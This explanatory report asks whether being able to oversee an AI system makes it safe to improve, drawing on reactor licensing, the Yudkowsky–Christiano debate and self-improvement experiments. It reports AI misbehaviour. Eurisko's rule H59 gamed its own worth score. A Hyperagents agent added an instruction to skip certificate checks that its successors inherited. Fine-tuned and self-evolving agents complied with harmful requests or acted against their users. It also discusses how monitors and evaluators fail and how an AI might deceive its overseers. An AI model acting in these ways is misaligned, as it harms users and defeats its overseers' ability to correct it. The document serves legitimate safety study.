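# Does being able to oversee an AI system mean being able to improve it safely?

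## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that run AI systems oversee them by logging what they do, checking samples of their work and keeping the means to switch them off. The same companies want more capable systems. The claim is that if staff can run a system, see its mistakes and stop it, they can also make it more capable, or let it improve itself, without adding to the risk. Whether this is true is a question in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm. The answer depends a good deal on what "oversee", "improve" and "safely" mean.

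Nuclear regulators have long treated overseeing a plant and improving it as separate abilities. In the United States, a reactor operator needs a personal licence to work the controls. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the requirements. The operating test draws on tasks such as moving the plant between shutdown and a designated power level, recognising alarms and acting on them, and knowing the emergency plan. The written examination covers reactor theory and the design of the core. A licensed operator can therefore run the plant, read its condition and shut it down, and knows a fair amount about how it works, but the licence gives no right to alter the plant. It covers only the controls it names at one facility, so an operator who moves to another plant needs a new licence. Senior operators, who direct the others, may be examined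 on how to obtain authority for a design change, but their licence does not give them that authority.

That authority involves the company that holds the plant's own licence, and sometimes the regulator. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company may make many changes on its own judgement if it keeps a written evaluation of why each one did not need a licence amendment. A change needs an amendment first if it meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the method of evaluation used in the plant's safety analysis. For plants licensed under another part of the code, eCFR's *Issuance of amendment* adds that a material alteration needs a construction permit before the regulator amends the licence, so the owner has to repeat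 an early stage of licensing.

The rules for reactors do not treat every change as dangerous, and people who know a plant well make routine changes to it without asking anyone. They can do this because engineers have already written down the accidents that matter and can compare a proposed change against them. AI developers have much less information for judging a change when the system takes part in its own redesign, which no reactor does. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody yet has a clear framework even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

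### What an overseer can do

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, an AI system that accepts tasks from programmers, edits their code and runs tests on the result. The company logs the assistant's actions and can switch it off. It wants a more capable assistant.

"Overseeing" the assistant could mean that the company can run it, monitor it or govern it. Running it means giving it work, setting its permissions and shutting it down. Monitoring it means following what it does and telling good work from bad. Governing it means deciding who may change it, on what evidence, and who is responsible for the result. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that change themselves, makes a similar distinction. It uses "human control" for the practical means of inspecting, redirecting, interrupting or correcting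 a system, and "governance" for the arrangements an organisation uses to authorise changes and review decisions.

A company can easily have one of these abilities without the others. It may log every edit but employ nobody who can tell which edits are wrong. It may monitor the assistant closely but still let any engineer with a password deploy a new version. An off switch helps only if the company learns of the problem before the damage is done.

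In this report, oversight means the ability to run a system, see what it does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. The overseer is whoever does this, whether a person, a team or another AI system. The definition does not include the ability to predict what a proposed change will do. If overseers could by definition always tell safe changes from unsafe ones, it would be trivially true that being able to oversee a system means being able to improve it safely. The question is whether being able to oversee a system as it is now also gives an overseer the ability to predict the effects of changing it.

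### What counts as an improvement, and as a safe one

An improvement is any lasting change meant to make a system more capable, whoever makes it. One-off help does not count. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A standing instruction to run the tests first changes all the agent's later work, whereas a reminder attached to a single submission changes only that submission.

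The company could get a more capable assistant in several ways. Its staff could retrain the model on corrected solutions. The assistant could propose changes, such as a new standing instruction or new training examples, for the staff to approve or reject. The assistant could also change itself or build its replacement without anyone deciding on the individual steps.

In practice the last two overlap. Conitzer asks whether a process still counts as self-improvement if people only supply hardware or approve the steps that the AI proposes. He worries that people may at some point stop following what is going on and let it continue anyway because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail, who may never go against an opaque program that has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers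 could find it even harder to overrule a system that understands the proposed change better than they do. A signature on each change is evidence of governing, but the person who signed may have deferred to the system without judging the change.

A successor is the system that an improvement produces, whether a modified version of the old system or a new model. The term is useful because a successor can inherit things that nobody meant to pass on. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites a second agent that does the tasks. The first agent also rewrites its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The rewriting agent then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Successors inherited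 the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that had not been used in the improvement process, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

A safe improvement is one that leaves the risk no higher than if the system had been left unchanged. This standard is relative, like the reactor rule, but stricter, because the reactor rule allows a minimal increase. The successor need not be proven harmless, and a change that repairs a dangerous fault can easily meet the standard. Risk here includes how much harm a failure would do as well as how often failures happen. For example, suppose the present assistant makes one destructive edit in 10,000 and can reach only a test copy of the code, while a successor makes one in 20,000 but writes directly to a bank's live systems. The successor is more reliable but may well carry more risk. Neither better behaviour on the old tasks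 nor a lack of known dangers is therefore enough to show that an improvement was safe. Conitzer concludes that as long as people do not understand the risks of self-improvement, they are in no position to assert that it is safe.

### Three versions of the inference

People who move from "we can oversee it" to "we can improve it safely" may have quite different claims in mind.

- The logical version: if someone can oversee a system, any change to that system is safe.
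- The practical version: whoever can oversee a system can tell a safe change from an unsafe one before harm is done.
- The inductive version: if generation *n* of a system can be overseen, so can generation *n* + 1.

The logical version is false, as one counterexample shows. Suppose the company oversees its present assistant perfectly, then trains it further (fine-tunes it) on ordinary, harmless material. Pu and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, note that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. The assistant may become better at programming but also more likely to write malicious software on request. That change would be unsafe even though the company could still watch the old system and switch it off, and nobody had slipped in anything harmful.

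A defender of the inference could reasonably reply that the company would test the retrained assistant, find the fault and go back to the old version. That may be right, but it gives up the logical version of the claim for the practical one. The dispute is over the practical and inductive versions.

Under the practical version, some changes can be unsafe as long as the overseer catches them in time. There are decent reasons to think an overseer often can. The company knows its assistant's usual faults, can compare the successor's actions with a log, and can test the successor on a copy of the code before any customer depends on it. In the Hyperagents experiment, the bad change was an added instruction, and a security engineer who read it would presumably have objected.

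But somebody has to read the instruction and know why certificates matter. A team that looked only at how many tasks the successor completed could easily have let it through. The practical version therefore depends on whether the overseer's checks cover what changed, and whether they do so before the change causes harm. It could hold for a new standing instruction but fail for a retrained model, where the change is in many numerical weights and there is no sentence to object to. A related difficulty is covered by the reactor rules, under which a change in the method of evaluation is itself a ground for requiring an amendment, even if the new method gives a reassuring answer.

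### Recursive self-improvement and the inductive version

The inductive version matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The statistician I. J. Good (1966, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965) argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

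The philosopher David Chalmers, who gives the argument its best-known modern statement in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes the passage without that proviso. He then sets out the reasoning one generation of machines at a time. If a machine is more intelligent than people, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to the next.

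The inductive version has the same structure as Chalmers's argument, with oversight in place of intelligence, but his reason for each step doesn't carry over. He argues that a more intelligent machine is better at designing machines because design is an intellectual task. Nothing comparable makes the overseer of generation *n* better at judging generation *n* + 1. The overseer may be the same team, with the same tools, facing a more capable system. To oversee that system, the team would need better tests, better tools, or help from generation *n* itself. Such help is close to what Good's proviso requires.

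In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between capability and control as *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and *C*<sub>control</sub> for society's combined capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, *G* widens. They note that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare. So the inductive version could hold for several generations and then fail, which would make it false, because it is a claim about every *n*. Even if oversight had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each improvement, independently of the others, its chance of surviving ten in a row would be only about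 60 per cent.

The step is harder to check when the process of improvement is itself among the things that change. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for that situation, a narrower use than the general one above. They separate the policy *h*, which is how the system does its tasks, from the inductive bias *B*, the choices that govern how it learns, and from the update function *U*, the procedure that revises *B*. In slightly simplified notation, with *F* for feedback on past performance and a prime for the new version of each part, the recursive step is

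(*B*′, *U*′) = *U*(*B*, *h*′, *F*).

*U* appears on the right as the procedure being applied and on the left, as *U*′, as one of its own outputs. For a coding agent, an instruction to run tests before submitting belongs to *h*, and a rule for choosing which corrected solutions to train on belongs to *B*. *U* is the procedure that rewrites such rules. The process is recursive in the strict sense once the agent revises that procedure and then uses the new version. It can still include human approval.

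For the coding-assistant company, this means that the depth of a change is separate from the number of people who approve it. The staff might review a single revision to *U* by hand, find nothing wrong, and approve it, which would change how the assistant generates and tests every later revision. To judge that revision, they would need to know what kind of successors it tends to produce after several rounds, and they may learn little about that from their experience with the present assistant.

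The practical and inductive versions can also fail separately. The company may correctly find that one successor is safe, then discover that this successor's work is too intricate for its staff to judge. The improvement did no harm, but the staff have lost the ability they used to approve it, which they will need for the next one. Conversely, the staff may remain able to oversee every generation but miss a harmful change, which does damage before anyone corrects it. In the comments on Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debate a claim close to the inductive version, that AI help with design in year *N* makes control no harder in year *N* + 1.

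## The dispute over whether self-improvement adds a new problem

The Arbital page under which Yudkowsky and Christiano argue describes a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. Such a system is very powerful, but its builders understand the algorithms it runs on, and it does not modify itself much. Its power may come simply from scale. The page gives the example of methods akin to deep learning that run on a cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's and can work out how proteins fold or design nanotechnology. People constantly monitor the system's processes and the problems it is working on.

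This is attractive because it would make several hard problems much simpler. Developers would worry less about whether a system that can rewrite itself keeps its goals and safeguards (reflective stability). It would also be easier to limit dangerous capabilities, and to keep a goal attached to the right things when the system's picture of the world changes. In the coding-assistant example, the company's staff would have one assistant to understand instead of a series of them.

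Developers who forgo self-improvement lose whatever capability it would have brought, and nobody knows how much that is. Yudkowsky thinks the option matters if developers reach advanced AI at a point where the loss is small. A large organisation with a lead could then do without self-improvement and still stay ahead of a medium-sized rival. If the loss is large, developers would have to agree among themselves to go slowly. Christiano expects such an agreement to fail unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is dire.

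An AI system could also improve itself even if its developers decided not to build a self-improving one. Arbital compares this to people, who can't rewrite their own brains but built calculators that do arithmetic in a way brains do not. An assistant that cannot change its own weights might similarly write a program that takes over part of its reasoning. Its overseers would have to recognise such a program as an improvement, and they could miss some cases.

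It is also unclear where self-improvement begins. A commenter asks about a system that keeps finding better features in its data and retraining itself on them. Yudkowsky notes that one could call any neural network self-improving while it trains, but that ordinary training does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. By that test, whether the commenter's system counts as self-improving depends on whether people can still understand what its new features mean.

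### Christiano's objection

Christiano sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Programmers already build AI with powerful software tools. These tools will improve until people no longer add anything, and along the way people may come to understand the resulting systems better or worse. If developers have solved the control problem for a non-self-improving system, he does not see why self-modification would change the character of the problem.

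He then tries to restate Yudkowsky's worry. AI systems might become extremely good at designing capable AI but much worse at making AI controllable. People would then need a control method that carries over to each new design without help from the AI that produced it, and they may be doomed if no such method exists. On this account, the problem comes from the gap between the two abilities, so even a harmless design program would cause it if the program could build ever stronger systems but couldn't help people control them.

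An AI might also build successors that nobody asked for. Christiano argues that once an AI does things its developers don't want, they have already lost control of it, so the successor is not a further loss of control. He allows an exception if progress is extremely fast. A project that had held off every outside competitor could then have its own AI create one that quickly grew powerful or stayed hidden while it grew.

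The exception seems to me wider than he allows, if risk includes how much harm a failure does. Staff can stop an assistant that misbehaves on the company's servers by switching it off, but the failure is much worse if the assistant has already built a stronger copy elsewhere.

Yudkowsky replies that these are the scenarios that worry him. He also thinks it extremely probable that AI which creates other AI will help "not at all" with alignment and control unless the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is fully solved.

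### What happened with Eurisko

Yudkowsky's main example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1976. Yudkowsky says that it improved itself somewhat, but that Lenat still had to handle every problem of control. Yudkowsky views natural selection's creation of humans the same way, presumably because evolution made people clever without making them care about spreading their genes.

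Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that an operation that has often succeeded is worth generalising. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains that the program stored its rules in the same format as its other concepts, so rules could operate on rules. It also scored each rule's usefulness, called its Worth, up to a maximum of about 1,000.

Eurisko did get better at some tasks. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet, and had it fight simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computer time. It won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most other entrants brought about 20 large ships. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

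Lenat supplied most of the control. About every 12 hours he reviewed the results, deleted rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself roughly 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent. He had also let Eurisko modify its own control code, which decides what to work on next, but its attempts always produced bugs.

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why. He watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in the journalistic profile *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, calls H59 a heuristic that had in effect learned to cheat. Lenat found such behavior hard to stop, because the rules had access to any safeguard he might write. He finally added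 a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Eurisko did help a little, however, so "not at all" is too strong even for this case. Lenat describes how it loosened the conditions of another rule, H12, by changing an AND to an OR. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but the rule was never really relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the bad edit. It followed these only some of the time while it recorded how well they worked. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a rule's conditions, became permanent, as did a variant of another.

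The two episodes differ in what the program could measure. It could count how often the loosened rule was relevant, so it could learn from the mistake. With H59, the score itself was wrong, and because the program judged rules by their scores, it could not detect the error. A person found it by looking at what the rule was doing.

Lenat's account also contains some evidence that capability and control can go together, since Eurisko became better at improving itself and easier to inspect for much the same reason. For years its attempts to write new rules failed, which he blames on the long, opaque blocks of code in the old ones. As he broke these blocks into small labelled pieces, their average length fell from 60 lines to 3 and the program began to write useful rules. Storing the control structure explicitly also let Eurisko explain its actions better and detect when it risked an endless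 loop.

Eurisko is weak evidence about present systems, because it is a single program from more than forty years ago and nobody used it to work on control. Still, the same process produced both the rules that helped Lenat and the cheating rule, which did not help him.

### Why AI might help less with control than with capability

Christiano was not convinced by Yudkowsky's claim and looked for reasons that might support it. He thinks the most likely reason is that developers can validate work on AI capability by experiment but may not be able to validate work on control without asking a person.

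If the coding assistant proposes a faster training method, the staff can run and time it. If it proposes a monitor for malicious code, they can check that the monitor catches the examples they planted, but somebody still has to judge whether those examples resemble what a real successor would write.

Christiano describes two ways in which this could become serious. Human feedback could become the bottleneck, because the AI is so cheap and fast, or so much more capable than people, that they cannot usefully supervise it. Tasks that depend on human feedback could also be harder for AI to learn, because their goals are vaguer and fit the structure of the world less well. He accepts both as plausible reasons why people might keep a comparative advantage in control work, but thinks there is a good chance of working around them. His proposal, iterated amplification, gives AI assistants to the person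 judging the work. He does not think either reason supports the conclusion "not at all".

That concession may weaken his argument more than he suggests. If people remain better than AI at control, then as AI takes over more of the other work, progress on control will depend more on people working at human speed.

Control may also be harder than capability. Christiano grants this possibility but calls it irrelevant to the dispute. He argues that if people could solve the control problem anyway, people with AI systems would have a comparable chance, and AI would only speed up the process.

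A small calculation brings out what this reply assumes. Let *T*<sub>cap</sub> be the time that people working alone would need to reach some dangerous level of capability, and *T*<sub>con</sub> the time they would need to learn to control it. Suppose AI speeds up capability work by a factor *a* and control work by a factor *b*. Control is ready in time if

*T*<sub>con</sub> / *b* ≤ *T*<sub>cap</sub> / *a*.

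If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and AI has no effect on which comes first, as Christiano says. Suppose capability would take people 10 years and control would take 8. If AI makes both go five times as fast, capability takes 2 years and control takes 1.6. If AI speeds up only capability work, as Yudkowsky expects, capability takes 2 years and control still takes 8. In this example, AI can speed up control work slightly less than capability work, but control is ready in time only if that work goes at least four times as fast.

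They disagree about whether AI's help with control grows about as fast as its help with capability. Christiano's reply about difficulty assumes it does, and the problem of validation is a reason to doubt it. Another reason, which neither of them mentions, is that some control work consists of waiting, for instance to see how a system behaves over months of use, and even a brilliant AI researcher can't do much to shorten the wait.

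### How many rounds of design there are

Christiano concedes the most about the number of design rounds. Once AI does the designing, there may be many more rounds, and a failure in one carries over into the rest. He is "certainly willing to grant" that having to keep updating the methods of control for a while makes the problem materially harder, especially if those methods depend on details of the systems. Keeping one design for longer can therefore help. But he thinks this trades some usefulness for slightly more safety, while Yudkowsky seems to be looking for a difference in kind.

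Christiano is confident partly because he expects few rounds of self-improvement to matter. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from his blog, notes that ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold. By then the AI is so much better at designing AI that the earlier work is obsolete. He therefore thinks it is misleading to speak of billions of changes rather than tens at most.

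The more changes a system goes through, the more reliable each one has to be. If failures are independent, a developer who wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten changes without a failure can accept about a 1 per cent chance of failure in each. For a billion changes, the acceptable chance is about one in ten billion.

Christiano adds that developers can bundle small changes together, and that waiting for a 30 per cent gain before deploying anything would slow them down by less than a quarter. The old version can also monitor the new one and evaluate its output, which is easiest when the new version is only slightly better. He worries most about bugs that would hide themselves, but he thinks they are unlikely. Such a bug would have to subtly change what the program aims at while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and AI design generally has no adversary looking for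 one.

I find the arithmetic more convincing than the conclusion. A system that makes the first ten rounds obsolete may still inherit faults from them, as the Hyperagents successors inherited the instruction to skip a certificate check. It will also go on to make further rounds of its own. H59 is also a problem for the argument about adversaries, because nobody was trying to corrupt Eurisko's scores. The program kept whatever scored well, including a rule that did so by cheating. In Christiano's favour, H59's cheating was not hidden, and Lenat found it by watching.

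### What Christiano's claim assumes

Christiano claims that if people can solve the control problem for the AI systems of year *N*, then AI help with design adds no significant difficulty in year *N* + 1.

This claim is weaker than the inductive version of the inference. The systems of year *N* + 1 might still get out of control because they are so much more capable, whoever designed them. The claim also does not apply if nobody has solved the control problem for year *N*. Christiano can hold it and still be very alarmed about developers who hand AI design to systems they do not yet control, so a warning from him about the systems of 2026 would not contradict it.

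"Solve" also has a strong meaning here. In the essay on stable self-improvement, Christiano imagines an AI that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do. If it considers building a successor, by assumption it will estimate the value of the successor's existence no worse than people would. It will also weigh caution against speed as they would. He concludes that people could safely delegate the problem to such a system, and he doubts that the logical puzzles about a system trusting its own reasoning would get in the way.

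Oversight requires much less, since the coding-assistant company can oversee an assistant that does not share anyone's values. So even if Christiano is right, the company can't use his claim to justify letting the assistant design its successor.

An AI that does not share people's values might have its own reasons to be careful about improving itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that creates it for much the same reasons that AI could threaten people, so AI systems able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so. Salib accepts that some systems might be able to improve themselves but be unable to recognise the danger, which would be another case of uneven abilities. Others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves without risk to themselves. This would not protect people if the successor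 were aligned with a misaligned AI.

### Whether capability brings control with it

If developers needed the same skill to improve AI and to control it, AI's help with control would have to keep pace with its help with improvement. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to the view that they do. He believes that developers must learn to train AI on tasks too hard for people to supervise before they can achieve self-improvement and superhuman AI, and that they will succeed. He is also optimistic about training AI to follow instructions and be honest where people cannot check, because these are tasks of the same kind. If developers never learn to train AI on such tasks, he expects AI's capabilities and risks to be much more limited.

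In a comment on *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that developers who can build very superhuman AI can very likely build AI capable of following instructions and being honest. But he argues that the AI could still intentionally disobey or lie, and that the developers may be unable to prevent this.

He also thinks that developers could get the capability without the supervision. A system may carry over what it learned on tasks that people can check to tasks they cannot, much as people do. It may also learn from flawed feedback, as a coding assistant that sometimes games its tests would still learn a lot about programming from them. And AI research itself may not need superhuman supervision, because people can in principle supervise its tasks and measure the results. He sees the main obstacle as the fact that some of those tasks, such as large training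 runs, are expensive and happen only a few times.

Greenblatt points out that even if people could supervise honesty on any given task, training on that supervision would guarantee honesty only on average. An assistant could report honestly 9,999 times in 10,000 and still be dishonest about the successor it has just designed.

Barak replied that the essay did not try to justify his optimism and that he would rather see empirical progress than more discussion. He also worries about self-improvement. One of the scenarios he considers risky is a company that keeps its models for internal research and uses them to train new versions of themselves, without the testing that comes with outside use.

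Greenblatt's distinction seems right to me. It removes one reason to expect *b* to keep up with *a*, though it does not imply that *b* is zero. He expects the pursuit of useful AI to solve some alignment problems, because customers want systems that perform reasonably well, but he does not expect it to produce much protection against a system that deliberately deceives its overseers. If he is right, this pursuit will help AI developers most with ordinary faults and least with the faults that Yudkowsky worries about.

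### What would favour each side

The cleanest test would compare two successors of about equal capability, one designed by people and the other by AI. If Christiano is right, the AI-designed successor should be no harder to control. If monitors and tools for reading a model's internal workings succeeded on the human-designed successor but failed on the AI-designed one, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Developers would have to run this test fairly early, while people can still design a system as capable as the one the AI designs.

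They could also try to measure *a* and *b* by giving capability problems and control problems to two groups of researchers, one working with an AI system and one without. A control problem might be to find faults that someone else had planted in a model. The results would support Yudkowsky's view if the AI greatly sped up the capability work but hardly helped to find the faults, or if it wrote control proposals that reviewers liked but that missed the faults. Similar gains on both kinds of problem would support Christiano's view, if they stayed similar over several generations of AI.

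If AI took over designing AI systems and the effort needed to control them then rose faster for the same gain in capability, that would count against Christiano. Showing only that control takes more effort every year would not be enough for Yudkowsky's side, because Christiano accepts that control may be hard whoever designs the systems.

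## Identifying what a change alters and retesting the result

Somebody has to decide which of the old system's test results still apply to the new one, whether people or an AI designed the successor. The answer depends on what changed.

### Sorting changes

The table sorts changes by what they alter, with an example of each for the coding-assistant company. Changes lower in the table tend to undermine more of the old evidence.

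| What changes | Example | What a reviewer can read | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts | An instruction to run tests before submitting | The whole change | Tasks that use the tool or instruction |
| Memory | Notes on which patches customers accepted | Each note, though there may be thousands | Behaviour with the notes loaded, again as they build up |
| Weights | Retraining on corrected solutions | The training data, but not what the model learned from it | Everything the company relies on |
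| Training procedure | A new rule for choosing those solutions | The rule | Every model trained under it |
| Evaluator | A new test for accepting versions | The test | The evaluator, then every version it accepts |

Some changes belong in several rows. Pu and colleagues describe MASS, a system that alternates between redesigning its workflow and retraining its model. It then uses the retrained model to do the tasks, propose further changes and judge them, so retraining MASS also replaces its evaluator. Choosing training data is part of the training procedure, and models increasingly do it themselves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a model collects data, filters it and learns from what is left. A reviewer could read the filtering rule but not all the data that passes it.

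*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A company that ran such an agent could test its way of making changes, but would have no pause in which to test each change before the agent first used it.

Pu and colleagues divide each round of improvement into four stages: diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and update. The system or its staff work out what is going wrong, draft possible changes, decide which to accept, and install them. Separating these stages helps to show where a fault came from. If the company's logs record only whether customers accepted a patch, diagnosis will miss insecure patches that customers accepted. The update can fail even when the proposal was good. Pu and colleagues cite work in which agents wrote useful instructions for themselves but then failed to look them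 up or follow them. The company should therefore test the installed system, with its memory and tools attached, as well as the proposal.

These four stages produce new tools, notes and weights. A change to the training procedure or the evaluator alters the stages themselves, so most of its effects appear only in later versions.

### When the evaluator changes

Suppose the company has used the same evaluator to accept twenty versions of its assistant, and all twenty behaved well in use. That record is a reason to trust version 21, because the evaluator has not yet accepted a bad version. If the assistant then rewrites the evaluator, the record is no longer a reason to trust the next version, because the company doesn't yet know what the new evaluator will accept.

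The scores also stop being comparable. If version 20 scored 80 on the old test and version 21 scores 90 on the new one, the assistant may have improved or the test may have become easier. Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which a system's skills and its evaluator changed together. When the evaluator lost its fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost every report, while a separate skill score rose. In other work they cite, a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse.

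Developers can't keep the same evaluator forever, however. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation does not keep up with a system's growth. A test that every version passes doesn't help developers choose between them. When developers change the evaluator, they can run the old versions through the new one to make the scores comparable again. This recovers some of the lost evidence, provided that they kept the old versions and have checked the new evaluator separately, for instance on faults they planted. If they skip that check, all the scores could be wrong in the same direction.

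### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program, changes a great deal about an AI agent without changing the evaluator. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but it tests its rewrites instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent edit its own code, tests the edited agent on a set of coding tasks and adds it to the archive. Later rounds can build on any agent in the archive, including ones that were not the best at the time.

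*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that a self-editing system increased the share of problems it solved from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. The gains depended on both the self-editing and the archive of earlier agents. When the researchers kept the editing agent fixed, the system could not keep improving, and when they always built on the newest agent, it made very little progress.

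As these agents got better at coding, they also got better at editing themselves, because editing an agent is a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this would not hold for most other skills, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry need not get better at rewriting its own code. The original system also used a fixed, handwritten procedure for choosing what each agent should improve next. Their successor, DGM-Hyperagents, makes that procedure part of the code the agent can edit, so the process is recursive in the strict sense that Pu and colleagues use.

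On Polyglot, DGM-Hyperagents did about as well as the original, with its median score over five runs rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. It also improved at other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, where its score rose from 0 to 0.71. The initial score was 0 mostly because answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly.

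Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved. They applied procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The initial procedure typically failed to produce a better grader in 50 rounds. An evolved procedure, starting from the same initial grader, raised the score by 0.62. An evolved task agent paired with the initial procedure gained only 0.10. A reviewer who read only the part of the program that does the tasks would therefore have missed most of what the system had learned about improving itself.

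The agents could not edit the tests or the scoring, and in the main experiments they also could not edit the rule for choosing which agents to build on. This kept their mistakes visible. If they had been free to redefine accuracy, a drop in it might never have shown up. In one run, the agent in generation 64 predicted whether papers would be accepted with 61 per cent accuracy. Two generations later, accuracy was down to 52 per cent and the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers. Its stored notes recorded that an earlier change had over-corrected, and the next revision was an attempt to reverse it.

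Zhang and colleagues think keeping these parts fixed helps stability and safety but limits how far the system can modify itself. They suggest making selection and evaluation editable in future work, and have preliminary results for selection. The system could then change the component whose revision most undermines earlier evidence.

None of these scores would show whether an agent had become more likely to write malicious code. Hyperagents is also the system where Roesner and Kohno saw the instruction to skip certificate checks pass from one generation to the next.

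### Safety properties that nobody meant to change

Some evidence that improving an AI system can accidentally make it less safe is older than self-improving agents. Qi and colleagues' experiment with benign fine-tuning, first released in 2023, used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B, both now long out of date. They gave the models the same 330 harmful prompts, in 11 prohibited categories, before and after fine-tuning. According to Pu and colleagues, a single pass through harmless data made the models comply with harmful requests more often.

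Training a model on bad data in one narrow area can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice and in much smaller models.

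The coding-assistant company would not deliberately train on insecure code. But it might do so by accident if it retrained the assistant on patches that customers had accepted and many of those patches had security flaws that nobody had noticed.

Yong and Bach found that training could make a model less safe even when the training data contained nothing harmful. They studied open-weight models (ones anyone can download) that had been trained to reason through problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. After this training, some of the models justified answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose.

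Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they work. They call it misevolution when these changes lead to undesirable or harmful results, and they looked for it in the agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (how an agent's steps or models fit together).

Shao and colleagues tested changes to the weights using models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All of the models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two small Qwen2.5 models and checked safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually, so no single step clearly caused the decline. Another agent, which operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but not afterwards.

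The memory results are more striking because the weights did not change. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and kept a summary of useful strategies. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4 per cent when given the summary. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused still did not lead to a successful attack.

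Memory can also encourage an agent to repeat whatever worked before. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60 per cent of cases overall, leading models chose the action with the best record even though it was against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, 60 per cent is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, although both are capable models.

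For tools, Shao and colleagues tested agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. In over 76 per cent of cases, the agents wrote and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities. They also failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93 per cent of the time. For workflows, the researchers tested AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps, and found misevolution there too.

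Their formal description of these agents suggests a reason. Let θ stand for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. After task *i*, an update function *f* produces the next version,

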